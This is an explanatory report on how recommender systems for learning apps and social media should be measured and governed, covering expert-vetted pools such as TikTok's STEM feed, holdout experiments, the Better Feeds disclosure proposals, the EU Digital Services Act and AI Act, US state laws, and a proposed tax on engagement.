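Each step can also go wrong. Experts may approve accurate stories that teach little. Prerequisites can hold back children who are ready to move on, because short quizzes are unreliable. If a child has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly and the pass mark is four out of five, the child will fail 26% of the time. Allowing a second attempt with new questions would cut that to 7%, but more children would pass by guessing. Teachers could correct such mistakes if the app let them override the rule.

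A teacher who had to approve five stories a week for each of 30 children would make 150 decisions a week, and many teachers would soon approve everything without reading it. Approving a set of stories for the whole class once a term would be more realistic, though less precise.

POPROX also draws on a curated pool of articles, all from the Associated Press. Higley and colleagues rely on the agency's editorial standards and personalise only the selection. They expect the limited pool to reduce the risk of filter bubbles, since it has too few articles on any one subject to fill a reader's recommendations. Even with this pool, they noticed that their system favoured some topics over others, possibly because of an imbalance in its training data.

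The model they chose takes only headlines as input, so it couldn't use most of the other information that came with the articles, and they had to build a separate process to account for readers' stated interests. A learning app could have the same problem with outcomes and prerequisites. Filtering the pool before ranking avoids this, because the rules then work with any model. Engineers can also write automatic tests for the finished system, for instance to check that it never recommends a level 5 story to a child who hasn't passed level 4.

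### TikTok's STEM feed

TikTok has tried expert review on a much larger scale. Its STEM feed, a separate tab for videos about science, technology, engineering and mathematics, opened in the United States in March 2023. TikTok first identifies videos on these subjects, according to Mediaweek's *TikTok leans into fact checking process with STEM feed launch*. Common Sense Networks then judges whether each video is suitable for the feed, and the journalism institute Poynter assesses whether its information is reliable. TikTok's *Take discovery to a new level with the STEM feed* (2023) says a video must pass both outside checks to be eligible.

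In November 2024, TikTok turned the feed on by default for all users in the UK, Ireland, the US and Canada (TikTok, 2024), and in February 2025 it extended the feed to more than 20 countries in Sub-Saharan Africa (TikTok, 2025). TikTok's October 2025 guide for parents describes the feed as on by default for teenagers under 18 (TikTok, 2025). In January 2026, a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC, became the operator of TikTok in the United States (Duong and Naidu, 2026, *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations*), so parents and schools there should check whether the same reviewers still vet the feed.

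In its announcements, TikTok measures the success of its STEM feed by use. In 2024 it reported that 25% of teenagers visited the feed every week and that STEM content had grown by 35% since the launch. Neither figure shows whether anyone learned anything. A weekly visit could last ten seconds, and putting the tab in everyone's app by default should increase visits even if the videos are no better.

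The two outside checks cover whether content is suitable and reliable, but not whether it teaches. A video of a spectacular chemical reaction could pass both without explaining why the reaction happens. The feed is still a sensible defence against false or unsuitable content, but it lacks the stated outcomes and test items that would make it an educational recommender in OBER's sense.

The number of videos also makes vetting difficult. TikTok said in 2024 that users had published almost 10 million STEM-related videos in three years, or about 9,000 a day. Unless the reviewers can check that many, TikTok's first selection determines which videos they see. If that selection favours popular videos, the vetted pool will too.

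Vetting the STEM feed also does not change the other tabs, and a teenager can leave the vetted pool with a single swipe or tap. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2024) rated the neighbouring For You feed high risk overall, although it also said that recommended content could support learning.

TikTok could have evaluated the feed properly when it changed the default, by turning the tab on for a random half of teenagers in one country and inviting both halves to take the same science test a few months later. Comparing teenagers who visit the feed with those who don't would be much less informative, because the visitors are probably already more interested in science.

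### Which of these practices trials support

The NamazApp trial gives good reason to measure learning separately from engagement. The evidence is weaker for choosing the next lesson based on links between lessons and outcomes, since mastery in that trial was lower with this method than with a fixed sequence. The Taipei trial better supports matching difficulty to each student, which serves much the same purpose as prerequisites.

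The tutoring trial with about 80 students is only indirectly relevant to teacher approval. In two versions, the software could override students' choices. Students using one of these versions chose to spend significantly longer on the tutor than students using the other, and they had the highest scores, although the evidence on scores was weak. Overriding learners' choices therefore doesn't necessarily drive them away, but the trial didn't involve teachers overriding a recommender.

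The launch rule and the defences against inflated scores rest mainly on statistical reasoning. Some of them need no trial to support them, because simple arithmetic shows that an average rises when low scorers leave. Each team has to choose the exact limits, such as a 1% loss or a four-week delay, and justify them for its own learners.

The case for expert review also rests mainly on reasoning. To test it, a company could give two random groups of learners the same engagement-based recommender, one with a vetted pool and one with an open pool, and compare their delayed test scores. Adding two more groups, one with each pool, whose recommender optimises for mastery would show whether vetting still helps when the recommender uses the right metric.

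## Internal review, public disclosure and law

The reading app's launch rule protects children only while the company follows it. A manager under pressure can loosen the 1% limit, postpone the delayed test, or change a ranking weight without testing it. Internal controls make this harder. Laws can add outside pressure by requiring companies to disclose how they rank items or by restricting the signals they use.

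### Why companies abandon good metrics

Technology companies often give each team an objective and a few "key results", which are numerical targets for the quarter or year. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Feeds* that pay and recognition may depend on these results. A team whose key results are sessions and watch time gains nothing by protecting a mastery score, and may lose a bonus.

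Learning data also arrive late. Suppose the reading app's team starts a trial in week 6 of a 13-week quarter. It has session counts by week 8. But the children don't take their test until week 14, after four weeks of lessons and a four-week delay. By then, managers have already judged the team on its sessions.

In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, who spent four and a half years at Meta, described the same reluctance to wait for results. He also recalled publishers telling Meta that its incentives led them to publish things they weren't proud of. A company could learn of a problem earlier from complaints like these than from its retention figures.

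Weights can also gradually increase without anyone choosing a new policy. If five launches in a row each raise the weight on clicks by 10%, it ends up 61% higher, though no single change looks large. Clicks can gain influence even at a fixed weight, because a more accurate click model spreads its predictions further apart.

### Controls inside the company

The reading app could start by making one named person outside the growth team, such as its head of assessment, responsible for the delayed test score. That person needs the power to stop a launch, because someone who can only advise will often lose arguments with a team that has a target to meet. They may reject too many launches, since a bad launch is embarrassing and a missed improvement usually goes unnoticed. If their bonus depends on test scores, they may also come to prefer easier tests, so somebody else should choose the questions.

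The company should also record every change to the weights, the prediction models and the candidate pool. Each entry would give the old and new values, the reason for the change, the person who approved it, and its expected and actual effects. To catch the five 10% increases, reviewers would have to compare each proposal with the original formula as well as the latest version.

Before launch, reviewers check each change against limits the company set in advance, including its guardrail metrics. A long-term holdout then shows whether changes that each passed review have together caused a loss. An outside auditor can check that the written record matches the software learners use.

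Companies can sustain long holdouts. According to Moehring and colleagues, Meta withheld advertisements from one group of users for years, and Twitter did the same with personalised feeds. Some companies have also cut back on ranking by engagement where they thought it did harm. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, told Hendrix that Facebook had removed some engagement terms from its ranking of political posts. Two other platforms at the 2023–24 workshop on non-engagement signals reported doing the same.

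These examples come from social media companies, and none of them shows whether a named owner or a record of changes works, so the case for those two practices rests on reasoning. An education company or a public broadcaster has a stated mission, which should make a purpose metric easier to defend. But a learning app that depends on subscriptions or advertising faces much the same pressure to grow, and its mission alone wouldn't protect the metric. Researchers could test the controls by comparing learning scores at similar companies before and after some adopted an independent owner.

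### The Better Feeds proposals

*Better Feeds* comes from 16 experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University. They want companies to reveal enough about their goals for outsiders to notice when short-term engagement has become the main one. Their core proposals cover disclosure, user choice and long-term experiments.

Platforms would disclose every source of data used in the ranking and the weight of each term. They would also publish the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users and those they use to judge their product teams. In the disclosures platforms had made under EU law by March 2025, Moehring and colleagues found nothing about how companies evaluate recommenders or the teams that build them. Only TikTok and Snap gave any information about weights, and both said that engagement signals counted most.

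Raw weights are easy to manipulate. A platform that measures viewing time in seconds instead of minutes can divide the weight by 60 without changing the ranking. Moehring and colleagues therefore propose multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its signal. If viewing time has a weight of 1 per minute and a standard deviation of 0.6 minutes, the product is 0.6. In seconds, the weight is 1/60 and the standard deviation is 36, so the product is still 0.6.

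To protect trade secrets, platforms would report only which quarter of the weights each term falls into, along with the overall distribution. This would hide some of the most important changes. For example, if the weight on clicks were already in the top quarter, a platform could double it without changing the quarter it reports. Outsiders might see from the distribution that some weight had grown, but not which one.

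On user choice, every platform would offer at least one recommender designed for long-term value, and would honour people's settings about what they do and don't want to see. Minors would get such a recommender by default. If a platform didn't know enough about what has long-term value for minors, it would have to give them an unpersonalised feed. This would give platforms a reason to find out, since personalisation is valuable to them.

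Moehring and colleagues define long-term value by what people want on reflection, and they expect platforms to support it with explicit evidence such as settings and surveys. An educational service could follow this definition exactly and still neglect whether students master the material, just as it could if it relied on satisfaction surveys.

The third proposal is a continuous series of holdouts, each lasting at least 12 months. Every year, a platform would freeze the design for a new representative group of users while everyone else received its updates. The frozen group would receive only updates that prevent direct and immediate harm without raising engagement or revenue. The platform would publish how many people in each group still used the service daily after one, six and 12 months, along with survey answers and measures of harm.

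An outside auditor would have to inspect both versions, because a platform that stopped retraining the frozen group's models would worsen that group's feed and make its own updates look better by comparison. Even with an audit, these holdouts would miss changes in what creators make, as do other tests that compare groups of users. A year may also be too short, since the decline in Facebook's holdout without quality terms is known only from its two-year result.

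### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, sets several rules for recommender systems. The strictest apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| DSA article | Applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms | Explain the main parameters of the recommender and any options for changing them |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess systemic risks, including those from the recommender's design |
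| 35 | Very large platforms | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |

The explanation required by Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) must be in "plain and intelligible language", according to DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*. *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, says the largest platforms must also pay for a yearly outside audit and give regulators and approved researchers access to data. But the Act does not make companies publish the targets they set for their teams.

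The European Commission, which enforces these duties on the largest platforms, preliminarily found on 6 November 2026 that TikTok had broken the Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* (European Commission) describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called the finding the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments, but investigators concluded that it had failed to analyse them properly or set suitable safeguards.

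The finding isn't final, and TikTok can still contest it. The Commission had already issued preliminary findings in February, on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and in July, on the protection of minors (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok called the February findings "categorically false". The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance, according to Stokel-Walker (2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). That would be about $11 billion on the $186 billion that ByteDance reportedly hoped to earn in 2025. The German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts five preliminary findings in all, but says TikTok has so far faced no far-reaching consequences (*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026).

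The case concerns a feedback loop that need not involve clickbait. A person could fall into a rabbit hole of honest, well-made videos about loneliness. Conversely, a feed of teasing titles on harmless subjects might waste a great deal of time without creating the kind of risk the Commission describes.

### Clicks and stated preferences in the guidelines on minors

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer to addressing clickbait (EUR-Lex, 2025). The Commission asks platforms to prioritise "explicit user-provided signals", such as surveys, chosen topics and feedback like "show me less". Platforms should use "implicit engagement-based signals", such as click-through rates and viewing time, only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests.

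A platform that followed this advice would weaken the main reward for a misleading title, the click. However, the guidelines only recommend ways to meet a broader legal duty. The Commission doesn't ban engagement signals in them or set a limit on clickbait. The Polish regulator UKE calls the measures "proportionate and recommended" in its notice *Guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025).

The advice has mixed effects for learning. The Commission wants platforms to protect minors from virtual rewards for repeated actions and to switch streaks off by default. Learning apps often use both to bring children back. But the Commission defines explicit signals by what minors say they prefer, and it doesn't ask platforms to measure what minors learn. A quiz result doesn't fit that definition well, because it shows what a child knows rather than what the child likes.

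Many learning apps will fall outside these rules. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores and publicly shares content for its users, so an app that offers only its own lessons would generally not count. The guidelines also exempt micro and small businesses, according to Mondaq's *Guidelines for the protection of minors under the Digital Services Act*, which describes the May 2025 draft.

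### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act regulates some educational software more directly. Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate learning outcomes, including where the results steer a student's learning at an educational institution. A school app that scored each child's mastery and then chose the next lesson could therefore count as high-risk. Its provider would have to manage risks, allow for human oversight and document relevant changes over the system's lifetime. That documentation would be close to the change record that the reading app needs.

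The list doesn't include ordinary content recommenders. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the recommenders of very large social media platforms, but the final Act leaves them out. An app that ranked lessons by clicks, without evaluating anybody, could therefore avoid duties that apply to one that measured learning. The high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so developers should check which date now applies.

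The Act also prohibits AI systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Commission warns, in a document on EUR-Lex, that systems that nudge children for commercial purposes could fall under this ban. A teasing title on a science video would rarely cause significant harm.

### American state laws and free speech

Between 2023 and 2024, legislators in 35 American states introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms, and more than a dozen became law. California and New York both passed laws in 2024 that limit the personal data platforms may use to recommend content to minors. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules.

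Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, also from 2024, is closer to *Better Feeds*. It requires platforms to disclose how they assess quality and users' stated preferences, and how much weight they give these relative to engagement. They must also disclose every product experiment on more than 1,000 users, including any negative effects. If companies complied fully, outsiders could learn of a launch that raised clicks while lowering satisfaction.

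Courts have blocked many state laws on online platforms while they consider whether the laws violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Opponents argue that choosing what to show people is a form of editing, and that a government can't dictate an editor's choices or force an editor to explain them. In a case brought by X, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit found that a California disclosure law was probably unconstitutional because it made companies reveal their policies on categories such as hate speech.

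California's law on feeds for minors has fared better in court. In late 2024 a federal district judge declined to block its feed restrictions. The judge distinguished ranking that conveys a point of view from ranking that is merely functional, such as optimising for time spent. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit also left those restrictions in place, though it blocked a rule on displaying like counts. Individual companies can still challenge the restrictions as they apply to their own feeds.

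Under this distinction, a platform that ranks purely by predicted viewing time would have a weak claim to be expressing anything, while one that demotes clickbait would have a stronger claim because it makes a judgement about quality. States might therefore find it easier to restrict engagement ranking than to require a particular remedy. Moehring and colleagues tried to allow for this by letting each platform decide how to define and measure long-term value, but they accept that courts might still reject laws based on their proposals.

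Moehring and colleagues also argue that laws against personalisation are misdirected. A recommender needs personal data to predict which videos a child would find worthwhile, or which lesson suits the child's level.

None of these European or American rules limits clickbait as such or requires a company to show that people learned anything from its recommendations.

### The engagement tax

Economists have proposed changing platforms' incentives without telling them how to rank. In Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, a platform orders news items by popularity:

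popularity = clicks + η × highlights

A highlight is a like, a share or a similar endorsement, and η is its weight relative to a click. People tend to click on items that fit their views and on items near the top. They highlight an item only if it is close to what they already believe, and people with extreme beliefs highlight more often. A higher η therefore gives extreme readers more influence over what everyone sees. In simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased a measure of polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8, and a measure of misinformation, based on how far the news that people read is from the truth, from 2.4 to 3.6.

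Engagement rises too, so the platform prefers a high η. The proposed remedy is a tax of τ on each highlight, which changes what the platform maximises to:

profit = clicks + highlights − τ × highlights

Germano and colleagues conclude that a higher tax leads the platform to choose a lower η, which reduces misinformation and polarisation. But the response may be more abrupt than they suggest. If the total number of clicks is fixed, profit is a constant plus (1 − τ) × highlights, where τ is the tax. The profit-maximising choice therefore switches from as many highlights as possible to as few as possible when the tax rises above 1. The tax would work gradually only if something else, such as the number of clicks, also changed with η.

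The result also depends on who highlights. Earlier research found no tendency for people with extreme views to highlight entertainment and other soft news more than others do. If everyone is equally likely to highlight, the model's conclusion reverses, and a higher η reduces both misinformation and polarisation. A tax would do harm in that case, which is one reason the researchers suggest different rates for different subjects.

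Germano and colleagues support their mechanism with surveys from Italy and the United States around Facebook's 2018 change, which gave more weight to shares and reactions. People who relied on the internet for political news became more likely to report extreme positions, compared with those who didn't. This is consistent with the model, but nobody has tested the tax itself, and the two groups' views may have been diverging for other reasons.

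A tax on highlights could encourage clickbait, because it leaves clicks untaxed. Suppose 100 people see each of the gallium videos. The teasing title gets 20 clicks and one share, and the plain title gets eight clicks and four shares. If a share counts as much as five clicks (η = 5), the plain video wins by 28 to 25. If the tax pushes η down to 1, the teasing video wins by 21 to 12. A tax meant to discourage clickbait would have to target clicks that disappoint viewers, which are much harder for a tax authority to count.

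### Cost and gaming

Long holdouts require a much larger share of users on a small platform than on a huge one. Moehring and colleagues want holdouts large enough to detect a change of about one percentage point. If half of users normally stay for a year, a platform with 100 million users would need to hold back about 20,000 (0.02%) for an 80% chance of detecting that change. An app with 100,000 users would need to hold back about 27,000, more than a quarter. With 50,000 users, holding back half wouldn't be enough. Small learning apps would do better to pool their results or run shorter trials with tests of learning, which can adjust for each child's starting score.

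A company could disclose one set of team targets and judge its staff by another, and outsiders would have no way to tell. Moehring and colleagues therefore want an independent auditor to check the targets. They would also let regulators exempt a target from disclosure if it would reveal an unreleased product. If regulators granted these exemptions freely, companies could hide a growth target by attaching it to a new feature.

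Creators can also exploit published weights, and the trade press has already turned X's into advice on what to post. Reporting only which quartile each weight falls into would make precise gaming harder. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, however, easier gaming can raise average quality, though users don't necessarily benefit. A learning app has a better option than a social network because it can publish its learning outcomes and the weight it gives each, and keep only the test questions secret. The easiest way for a lesson's author to raise the published score is then to teach the material.
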